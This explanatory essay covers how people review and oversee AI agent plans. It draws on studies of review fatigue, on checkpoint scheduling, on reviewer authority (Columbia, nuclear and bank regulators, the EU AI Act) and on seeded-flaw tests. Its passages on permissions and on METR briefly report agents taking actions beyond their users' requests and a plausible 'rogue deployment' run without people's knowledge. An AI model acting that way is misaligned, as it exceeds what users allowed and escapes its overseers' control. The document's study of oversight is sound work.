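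People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. These lapses explained most of the additional misses when the T was rare, though Dewis and colleagues doubt that mind wandering is the whole explanation. The meta-analysis gives another reason for doubt, since a wandering mind should also make people worse at telling targets from non-targets.

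Breaks and shorter queues might help a bored reviewer but wouldn't change how much evidence the reviewer demands, so it would be useful to know which explanation matters more. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help, nor did having them search in pairs. The only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but this also increased false alarms.

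A majority vote can even miss more problems than a single reviewer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of those images on average, and majority votes of seven people missed more. Voting strengthens whatever most people tend to do, so it helps only if the typical person is right more than half the time. The rarity of the problems reviewers are looking for is therefore another shared cause that can make separate reviewers fail together.

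Sorting plans by risk may help because it changes how often the reviewer encounters a flaw. Suppose 6 of the hospital's 120 plans have a serious flaw, and 4 of those are among the 12 plans with an irreversible step. A reviewer who takes the plans as they come encounters a serious flaw in one plan out of 20, compared with one in three in a separate queue of the 12 risky plans. Reading a plan is very different from scanning an image, so this benefit is uncertain, but sorting by risk is worthwhile anyway for the time it frees.

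### Calculating when to check

A reviewer also has to decide when to check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people supervise AI agents. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually searched step by step from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

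Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that finds the checkpoints with the shortest expected total time. It assumes that:

- each result is clearly right or wrong;
- the user doesn't know the task well, and so searches from the last checked step onwards;
- after one wrong step, every later step is wrong too;
- when a user confirms a step, all the steps before it are correct.

If every step takes the same time, the expected time from the last checked step *i* to the end of the task, with the next check at step *j*, is:

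*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*<sub>ok</sub> *R*(*j*) + Σ *P*<sub>*m*</sub> [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *R*(*m* − 1)]

*c* is the time a check takes, *P*<sub>ok</sub> is the chance that every step up to *j* is right, and *P*<sub>*m*</sub> is the chance that the first error is at step *m*. The sum covers steps *i* + 1 to *j*. Inspecting one step takes *d*, explaining the correction takes *f*, and redoing one step takes *r*. *R* is the shortest expected time to finish the task from a given step, so the calculation works backwards from the end of the task.

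In a shopping task with 8 steps, each step might take 20 seconds to redo. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 7 steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only 3 steps, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 7, the agent redoes 2 steps either way, and the early check saves only some of the time spent searching for the mistake.

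The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, the model's best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end when it got 99% right. If some steps were more error-prone than others, the checks clustered around the error-prone ones.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

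The agent made an error in six of each participant's seven tasks, so a more reliable agent would leave less time to save. The model also assumes that a user who checks will recognise an error, though participants failed to identify one in 5 of the 40 trials with the original eight people. Most importantly, it measures only time and assumes the agent can redo whatever it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

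For a step that nobody can undo, a different calculation is needed. A review is worth its time if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the step is a mistake, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose the hospital's deletion has a 1% chance of destroying appointments that would take staff 500 hours to reconstruct. The expected loss is 5 hours. A 12-minute review that catches half of such mistakes saves 2.5 hours on average, so it is easily worth doing even with an agent that is right 99% of the time.

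### Every step, the whole plan, or the irreversible steps

The hospital could put its checkpoints in three places.

| Checkpoint | Decisions for the reviewer | What the reviewer can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every step | Five, or dozens if the agent asks about each command | A wrong command at any point | Fatigue, and little sense of how the steps fit together |
| Once, before the work starts | One | A bad sequence or a missing safeguard | The reviewer can't see errors that arise during the work |
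| Before each irreversible step | One, before the deletion | A failed copy or a fallback that doesn't work | Someone must identify the right steps |

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared asking people about every action with asking about only some. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested.

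People who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and spent 142 seconds deciding. In another group, an AI model let 8 harmless actions through and left people to review the other 10, which included all 7 excessive ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions and spent 120 seconds deciding. Removing the harmless prompts saved time but apparently didn't improve people's judgement. However, with only 18 actions in total, people had little chance to get tired. Some may also have welcomed the extra help, since 88% of those who reviewed every action let the assistant phone the airport.

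A third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two thirds of the time. A standing rule saves attention only if it settles a decision in advance, as "Never delete a database until someone has restored its backup" would for the hospital.

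A whole plan at least gives the reviewer something worth reading. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans are among the most informative things agents ask people to approve, whereas most approval prompts show only a one-line command. But a plan describes what the agent expects to happen, while on Saturday night, just before the deletion, the administrator could see whether the copy had worked.

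The hospital would do best to approve the plan once and then stop the agent before the deletion. The planner listed the deletion as one of five ordinary steps, so a different person or program should mark which steps are irreversible. Stopping only at those steps also misses smaller excesses. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than they were asked without leaving their permitted workspace.

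Some developers already divide their attention this way. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automated approval for all coding but personally checks the reviews Claude writes of other people's code. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When more review does not help

The drawbacks of checking can outweigh its benefits. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases an online forum user who complained that supervising an agent took "several times longer than just doing it myself". Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the people who adopted it may have been more productive anyway. Delay can also be dangerous, for example when the plan awaiting review would close a security hole.

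Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible symptoms. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on the cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them. Better presentation also has limits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their new display made people faster but hardly more accurate.

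In the hospital's case, *q* is close to zero however long the review lasts, but a reviewer could read the result of a trial restore in a minute. So when reviewers are short of time, it may be cheaper to pay for a test than for another reviewer.

Attention probably helps most where people find it hardest to give. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced agent users, who rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so a reviewer can't rely on serious problems to stand out.

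### Signs that review has become a formality

The clearest sign of a rushed review is that it takes less time than reading the plan. A 1,200-word plan takes about five minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it after 40 seconds has not read it. Most approval software can record both times, and comparing them requires no judgement about the plan.

An approval rate near 100% is hard to interpret, because if 2% of plans are flawed, a perfect reviewer still approves 98%. The rate is more worrying if it stays the same when the planner changes or the plans get riskier, or if it climbs towards the end of each shift. It is also a bad sign if reviewers never ask questions, or if they spend as long on a routine plan as on one that deletes a database. A more direct test is to insert known flaws into some plans and measure how many of those flaws reviewers catch.

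These signs don't necessarily mean that the reviewer is careless. Someone with 120 plans and six hours cannot spend 12 minutes on each, and telling that person to be more careful won't give them more time. The manager who sets the workload can hire more reviewers, submit fewer plans or accept that most plans will get only a glance.

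## Giving reviewers the authority to change or stop a plan

Suppose the hospital's database administrator has enough time to read the plan and starts to doubt the nightly backup. The administrator can't prove it's broken, and reports to the project manager, who wants the move finished by Saturday. Whether the administrator can protect the appointments depends on what the hospital lets the administrator do about the doubt.

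A reviewer may have the power to comment on a plan, require an answer, delay the plan, veto it, or escalate a dispute to someone more senior.

| Power | What the administrator can do | If the administrator stays silent | Who must prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Tell the project manager that the backup may not work | The plan goes ahead | The administrator, who has to persuade the manager |
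| Require an answer | Make the manager reply in writing before the move | The plan goes ahead and the manager owes no reply | The manager has to give reasons, but also decides whether they are good enough |
| Delay | Hold the move for a week, or until someone tests the backup | The plan goes ahead on time | The administrator has to justify the delay, but not show that the plan is bad |
| Veto | Refuse the plan | The plan waits if it needs approval, and otherwise goes ahead | The manager if the plan needs approval, otherwise the administrator |
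| Escalate | Take the dispute to the chief executive | The plan goes ahead and the chief executive never hears of the doubt | Both sides, before someone who can overrule the manager |

Managers lose little by letting a reviewer comment, because they can ignore the comments. Requiring them to answer in writing constrains them more than it might seem to, since few want to sign a note saying that nobody has tested the backup and the deletion will go ahead anyway. A delay is most useful when a test can settle the disagreement. For example, a reviewer might hold the plan until someone restores last night's backup, which would show whether the backup works. Simply holding the plan for a week may only postpone the argument.

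A veto can make both the administrator and the project manager behave worse. If the hospital blames the administrator for a lost database but never for a late project, the administrator's safest course is to refuse anything doubtful, which will mean rejecting more good plans. The project manager may also take less care, expecting the administrator to catch any mistakes. ONR, the UK nuclear regulator, expects line managers to keep primary responsibility for safety however many people challenge them.

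Reviewers who change a plan can also lose their independence. An administrator who rewrites the fallback becomes one of its authors and no longer meets ONR's conditions. The nuclear industry's guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), allows oversight staff to give advice but not to become part of the process they oversee. Anyone who recently took part in a decision has to leave its review to a colleague. The hospital's administrator can avoid this problem by asking for a tested fallback and letting someone else design it.

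### When the reviewer doesn't answer

A plan can either proceed unless someone stops it or wait until someone approves it.

| The administrator | Proceeds unless stopped | Waits until approved |
|---|---|---|
| is ill and never opens the request | The agent deletes the old database on Saturday night | Nothing happens, and staff go on using the old database |
| doubts the backup but has no proof | The administrator must convince the manager before Saturday | The administrator withholds approval until someone restores the backup |
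| believes the runbook | The administrator says nothing, and the agent deletes the database | The administrator approves, and the agent deletes the database |

If the plan proceeds unless stopped, an administrator who has doubts must show that the backup fails, and may need the manager's permission to test it. If the plan waits for approval, the manager must show that the backup works. Neither rule helps when the administrator has no doubts, as in the original example.

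The choice matters more when reviewers are overloaded. If the hospital's lone reviewer leaves 90 plans unanswered at the end of the day, one rule lets them all go ahead unreviewed, and the other delays them all, even though most are sound.

Which rule is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a plan is flawed, *L* the loss if a flawed plan goes ahead, and *D* the cost of holding up a sound one. When the reviewer doesn't answer, going ahead costs *p* × *L* on average, and waiting costs (1 − *p*) × *D*. Waiting is therefore better if

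*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

How often the reviewer fails to answer affects how much the choice matters, but not which rule is better.

As before, the hospital loses 5 hours on average if the deletion goes ahead. Keeping the old database until Monday might take half an hour of staff time, so the deletion should wait for approval. Staff can reverse the earlier steps, so a mistake there might take only 20 hours to fix, or 0.2 hours on average if its chance is also 1%. Postponing the whole move might take 10 hours of rescheduling. On these figures, if the administrator hasn't answered by Saturday, the agent should carry out the earlier steps and stop before the deletion.

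This calculation assumes the reviewer behaves the same way under both rules. But when a plan waits for approval, everyone can see who is holding it up, and a reviewer under pressure may approve it without reading it, as many developers do with permission prompts.

### Engineers who had doubts but no power

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a clear example of reviewers lacking authority. In January 2003, about 80 seconds after launch, a piece of foam insulation broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing. On 1 February, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

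A team of engineers from NASA and its contractors had to assess the damage to Columbia's wing during the flight without a clear view of it, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for such pictures and eight missed opportunities to learn more. A Defense Department representative had begun looking for suitable equipment when the chair of the team managing the mission stopped the search.

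A contractor's manager had told the engineers that they could have pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

The team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He showed a printed copy to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command. The next day, someone in mission operations offered to pursue the request by another route. Rocha declined because it would still have needed the same managers' support.

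The engineers had also misunderstood the refusal, which was partly a reply to an earlier request from a different group and not necessarily a final answer to theirs. A rule requiring managers to answer each request in writing, with reasons, might have helped the engineers discover this and ask again.

NASA initially told the board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. Yet the safety staff who attended the relevant meetings were largely silent, and the most senior safety representative at headquarters, when asked about the pictures, deferred to the programme's managers. The board thought an organisation doing dangerous work should require proof that an operation is safe, and wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof".

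Funding and reporting lines help explain the silence. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to keep it in check. At the Johnson Space Center, one safety official held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and his duties included giving an independent assessment of his own activities.

NASA had already tried to fix this after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The commission that investigated the accident recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created the office within months, but its head had no direct authority, and safety work still depended on funding from other programmes and centres. In 2002, a task force again found that NASA had no independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a function one of "three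 keys" to each launch, so that nobody could launch without its agreement.

The engineers who were worried about Columbia's wing needed the power to order a photograph. A veto over the launch would have been a much greater power, but it wouldn't have helped them because the shuttle was already in orbit. Likewise, the power to order a trial restore is more useful to the hospital's administrator than the power to cancel the move. A test uses few of the project's resources, and it can change the manager's mind as well as the administrator's.

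More authority wouldn't have improved the engineers' analysis. They estimated the damage with a mathematical model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. The model predicted that the foam might have penetrated the wing's protection, but the team found reasons to discount the prediction.

The evidence that authority matters comes from case histories rather than experiments. Investigators start with a disaster and work backwards, so they tend to find people who were right but had no power. They don't count the times when similar doubts turned out to be groundless, or when reviewers with a veto approved something dangerous. The NASA case shows in detail how a lack of authority can keep a well-founded doubt from being acted on, but it doesn't show how many accidents reviewers with more authority would prevent.

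### What NASA changed

The board called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Under the full recommendation, which Spaceflight Now published, the authority would also decide what counts as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

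The Columbia Accident Investigation Board required NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before flying again, but not to have the authority working by then. Annual reports were to follow. NASA accepted the board's findings and promised to comply with its recommendations. A follow-up team at NASA also concluded that the agency's safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence".

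The NASA administrator appointed a Return to Flight Task Group to check independently whether the agency had carried out the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to the group's report on SpaceRef. According to BTW Media, NASA created independent engineering capacity and changed how its mission managers worked, but the group judged that NASA had met the intent of only 12 of the 15. NASA launched the shuttle Discovery in July 2005 anyway. Discovery's tank also shed a large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights again.

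The task group could assess NASA's work but could not delay the launch, so its finding on the remaining three recommendations was in effect only advisory. The new foam loss also shows that organisational reform has limits, since NASA still didn't fully understand why the tank shed foam.

### What bank and nuclear regulators ask for

Banks use statistical models, for example to estimate how many borrowers will fail to repay their loans. US regulators want banks to subject these models to effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who can bring about changes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It lists three requirements for reviewers: appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

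The agencies also state that the quality of validation (checking that a model works as intended) depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk department. This leaves banks free to decide where to place reviewers within the organisation. But the agencies still consider structure relevant, since they warn of conflicts of interest when the people who build models and those who validate them have different incentives.

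Banks generally validate a model before first using it, which is close to "waits until approved", but an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. In that case, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A hospital could adopt a similar exception for urgent plans, such as one that closes a security hole. The exception would not suit the deletion, because monitoring can't restore a deleted database.

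The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from this guidance because such systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their own risk management practices to choose suitable controls. The guidance also isn't enforceable. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents.

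The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) looks for reviewers to be outside the operational chain of command and to report directly to the most senior safety director, through whom they have access to the board. When reviewers send a letter of safety concern, ONR expects managers to reply formally, and managers who decide not to act should record why. If necessary, reviewers can advise managers to halt the work.

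ONR wants plant operators to have hold points for significant steps such as commissioning new plant. At a hold point, work stops until the challengers agree to continue. This gives the challengers something like a veto at a few critical steps, while the rest of the time they rely on written answers and escalation. The hospital could do the same by making the deletion a hold point.

The Safety Directors Forum adds that oversight staff should have a written mandate, endorsed at the top of the organisation. The mandate should let them choose what to examine, go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything they need to. If they can't resolve a serious concern through the usual channels, they should be able to take it straight to the chief executive or a member of the board.

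| | US bank regulators | UK nuclear regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Essential | Essential |
| Independence | Enough to remain objective | No responsibility for the activity, no stake in it and no part in the decision |
| Place in the organisation | Up to the bank | Outside the operational line, with access to the board |
| When managers disagree | Reviewers need the influence to get changes made, but there is no set procedure | Managers reply formally, and reviewers can escalate or advise a halt |
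| Default | Validation before first use, with exceptions | Reviewers' agreement at hold points |
| Legal force | Not enforceable | Advice to inspectors, supported by licence conditions |

Under the bank regulators' approach, moving a weak reviewer into a separate department achieves nothing. ONR's approach addresses the opposite problem, in which capable people can't get anyone to act, as happened with Columbia. ONR's approach is also easier to check, because an inspector can see whether managers answered a letter but can't easily measure a reviewer's influence.

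Procedures can still exist only on paper, as NASA's safety office did after Challenger. The hospital could check by asking when a reviewer last changed or stopped a plan against a manager's wishes, and what happened to that reviewer afterwards. If nobody can remember a case, either the plans have been very good or reviewers can't actually change or stop them.

The bank agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback, and ONR draws on licence conditions and international safety standards. Their advice fits what went wrong at NASA, but neither approach is based on experiments, and we can't tell from the advice how much each requirement contributes. The hospital could still start with the requirements that take little effort. For this review, the administrator could report to the director responsible for patient safety instead of to the project manager, and the manager could answer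 any objection in writing.

### The power to stop under the EU's AI Act

Under the current text of the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers will have to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

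Stopping a plan partway through can cause problems. If someone stops the hospital's agent just after it has closed the booking system, existing appointments remain but nobody can make a new one. The plan should therefore specify where the agent can safely stop and what staff must do next.

A stop button is also of little use if the reviewer expects to get into trouble for pressing it. Recital 73 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) calls for overseers to have the competence, training and authority for their role. But Article 14 doesn't specify whom they should report to or what happens when a manager disagrees with them.

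For most high-risk systems, Article 14 lets the system operate unless someone intervenes. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Each of them therefore has a veto, though a second human check may not reduce errors. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could be large, since police and border authorities are obvious users of these systems.

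None of these requirements applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Both dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in July. An agent that moves appointment records may not count as high-risk, so the hospital shouldn't wait for the Act before giving its administrator the power to stop such an agent.

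### What outside evaluators may ask and publish

Evaluators from outside an AI company depend on it for information and usually can't delay its plans. One of them is METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. With access to some non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It published this verdict in May, about three months after the date of the report. METR had the power to comment, and the advantage of doing so publicly.

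METR also assessed the risk of AI agents escaping human control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), writes that the companies gave this access under negotiated agreements and that each received a private report.

A METR researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in practice, every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. METR could ask whether a model could reason in something other than English, but could not make an open request such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors.

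Like the Columbia engineers, METR had to explain why information mattered before being allowed to see it. Specific questions can confirm a suspicion, but they are unlikely to uncover a problem that nobody has thought of. The hospital's administrator could likewise miss a flaw in the copying if the project manager answered only questions about the backup.

Lawyers and communications staff looked over the companies' answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. When METR could talk to a wider range of people, those people raised many considerations that the small group had not. Confidentiality therefore limited the review itself as well as what the public could read.

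METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes some of the compromises METR made. METR offered the companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without public notice, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR also discloses that AI companies have given it free access and tokens (units of model use). This tie is much weaker than the one between NASA's safety staff and the programmes that funded them, but an evaluator that will need a company's cooperation again has a reason to be selective about which disputes it raises.

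The terms didn't stop METR from publishing the uncomfortable conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR stands by its findings, but wants clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public. The nuclear industry's guide already has a similar rule. If an organisation puts any area off limits to its reviewers, it must do so formally, with approval from the same senior level that endorsed their mandate. An AI company could do the same, and publish a list of what its evaluators were not allowed to see.

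## Measuring what a second reviewer adds

Suppose the hospital's database administrator now has the information, time and authority to stop a bad plan, and the hospital is deciding whether to pay for a second reviewer. The second reviewer's own record is a poor guide, because someone who finds 75% of flawed plans adds nothing if the administrator already finds the same ones. The hospital needs to know how often the second reviewer would stop a flawed plan that the administrator had accepted. It can't learn this from ordinary work, because nobody hears about a flaw that both reviewers missed until something breaks. It can instead plant flaws in some plans, have both people review them, and count the flawed plans that only the second reviewer stops.

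### Seeding flaws into plans

Airports already do something similar. Checkpoint X-ray machines insert images of fake threats among the real bags, as Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, explains, so that screeners get better at finding the rare real ones. For plans, the test could go like this:

1. Take real plans that experts believe to be sound, and put one known flaw into each of 200 copies, for example by removing a step or replacing a tested fallback with an untested one.
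2. Slip the altered plans into the reviewers' normal queue without marking them.
3. Have both reviewers judge every altered plan without seeing each other's verdicts or comments.
4. Count a flaw as found only if the reviewer objects to that flaw. Someone who sends a plan back over its formatting will probably accept it the next time.
5. Count the flaws that only the first reviewer missed, that only the second missed, and that both missed.

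The approval software must withdraw each test plan after the verdict, or an agent may carry it out. A reviewer's false rejection rate is the share of sound plans in the queue that the reviewer rejects, so measuring it requires someone to check which of the rejected plans were sound.

In a department that handles 120 plans a day, adding two seeded plans a day would provide 200 in 100 working days. Reviewing them would take each reviewer 40 hours, at 12 minutes a plan. A quicker test, in which half the plans have flaws, would make the reviewers look better than they are, because people find a larger share of problems when problems are common.

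### Counting shared misses

Call the administrator A and the second reviewer B, and suppose the test gives these results.

| | B misses the flaw | B finds the flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses the flaw | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A finds the flaw | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

B misses 25% of all the flaws. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, B would also miss 25% of the 40 flaws that A missed, which is 10. B misses 30 of them, so it catches a quarter of A's misses instead of the three quarters expected under independence.

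The error correlation, phi, measures this overlap as a single number. To derive it, we give each flawed plan two scores. *X* is 1 if A misses the flaw and 0 if A finds it, and *Y* is the same for B. The average of *X* is A's miss rate, *p*<sub>1</sub>, and the average of *Y* is B's, *p*<sub>2</sub>. The product *XY* is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, *J*.

The covariance of two scores measures how much they move together. It is the average of (*X* − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(*Y* − *p*<sub>2</sub>), which expands to *XY* − *p*<sub>2</sub>*X* − *p*<sub>1</sub>*Y* + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>. The first term averages *J*, and the other three average −*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>, −*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> and +*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>. The covariance is therefore *J* − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>, the joint miss rate minus the rate expected if the misses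 were independent.

Phi is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two scores. Because *X* is always 0 or 1, *X*² equals *X*, so its variance is *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>², or *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>). The standard deviation is the square root of that. Rearranging gives

*J* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + phi × √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]

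In the example, *J* is 0.15 and *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.433. Phi is therefore 0.10 / (0.40 × 0.433), or about 0.58.

Phi can reach 1 only when both reviewers have the same miss rate. If B had missed all 40 of the flaws A missed, plus 10 others, phi would be only 0.87, even though B would be useless as a second reviewer. Phi is useful for comparing pairs of reviewers and, with a different formula, larger panels, but the share of A's misses that B catches is a better basis for deciding whether to employ B.

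That share can favour a weaker reviewer. Suppose a third candidate, C, misses 70 of the 200 flaws, 20 more than B, but A missed only 20 of those 70. C would then catch 20 of A's 40 misses, twice as many as B.

### How much the test can prove

The result that B missed 30 of A's 40 misses is less precise than it looks, because it rests on only 40 plans. Wilson's formula is a common way to find the 95% confidence interval for a proportion:

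[*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *x* = 0.75, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. B might therefore catch between 14% and 40% of A's misses, well below the 75% that independence predicts. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many plans.

Now suppose the test finds no joint misses because B caught all 40 flaws that A missed. As a rule of thumb, when no cases occur in *n* trials, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, so B's true miss rate on such flaws is probably below 7.5%. That would be strong evidence that B catches what A misses, at least for flaws like the seeded ones.

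But finding no joint misses is much weaker evidence if A misses very few flaws. Suppose A missed only 4 of the 200 flaws and B caught those 4. If B had a 50% chance of missing each flaw that A misses, B would still catch all 4 one time in 16. The hospital would have to seed more flaws, or harder ones, before concluding that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated.

### Flaws that a tester wouldn't think of

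A test is likely to leave out flaws like the hospital's broken backup, because whoever writes the test has probably read the same runbook as the reviewers and believed it. Testers also find it easiest to plant flaws visible in the plan, such as a missing step. Two careful reviewers may catch nearly all of those but both miss every flaw that comes from a false document. The test would then underestimate their joint miss rate.

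The mix of flaws also affects phi. Suppose the test has 100 missing steps and 100 false assumptions, and each reviewer misses 5 of the first and 45 of the second. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, they will have about 20 misses in common. With an overall miss rate of 25%, we would expect only 12 or 13 if their misses were unrelated across the whole test. Some flaws are harder for everyone, which is also one reason independently written programs fail together.

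It helps to report results separately for each kind of flaw. *Opioid Room of Horrors* does this for a hospital exercise with planted medication errors. Staff found or avoided a median of 6 of 8 errors and hazards, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy and 63% an expired drug. Nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates, and physicians were more likely to notice allergies. A nurse and a physician might therefore catch more together than two nurses would, although the exercise didn't compare pairs.

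The best seeded flaws probably come from the organisation's own accidents and near misses, because those flaws have already got past somebody. The hospital could recreate its backup problem by giving reviewers a test plan with a document that looks correct but is out of date. It should also give them access to the real system, because they couldn't find the flaw without it.

### When the second reviewer is worth the cost

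Suppose 2% of the hospital's next 10,000 plans are flawed, and real flaws get past the reviewers as often as the seeded ones did. Each reviewer also rejects 5% of sound plans, independently of the other. Under a veto rule, a plan goes ahead only if both reviewers accept it.

A alone misses 40 of the 200 flawed plans and rejects 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. B then stops 10 of the 40. B also rejects about 466 (5%) of the 9,310 sound plans that A accepted, or roughly 47 for each additional flawed plan it stops.

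B's time is a bigger drawback. At 12 minutes per plan, B needs 2,000 hours to review 10,000 plans. We assume each false rejection takes someone an hour to answer.

| | Overlap as in the test | Unrelated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Additional flawed plans stopped | 10 | 30 |
| Additional sound plans sent back | 466 | 466 |
| B's reviewing time | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Time spent answering false rejections | 466 hours | 466 hours |
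| Cost per additional flawed plan stopped | 247 hours | 82 hours |

The general rule is that B is worth employing if

*F* × *L* > *N* × *t* + *R* × *D*

where *F* is the number of additional flawed plans that B stops, *L* is the loss from each, *N* is the number of plans B reviews, *t* is the time per review, *R* is the number of additional sound plans sent back and *D* is the cost of each of those.

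With the confidence interval above, the break-even loss is between about 150 and 430 hours per flawed plan. B is worth the money if a flawed plan loses the hospital 500 hours, as losing the appointments would, but not if it loses 20, even if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. A hospital whose typical loss is 250 hours would need a bigger test before deciding, because its loss falls within that range.

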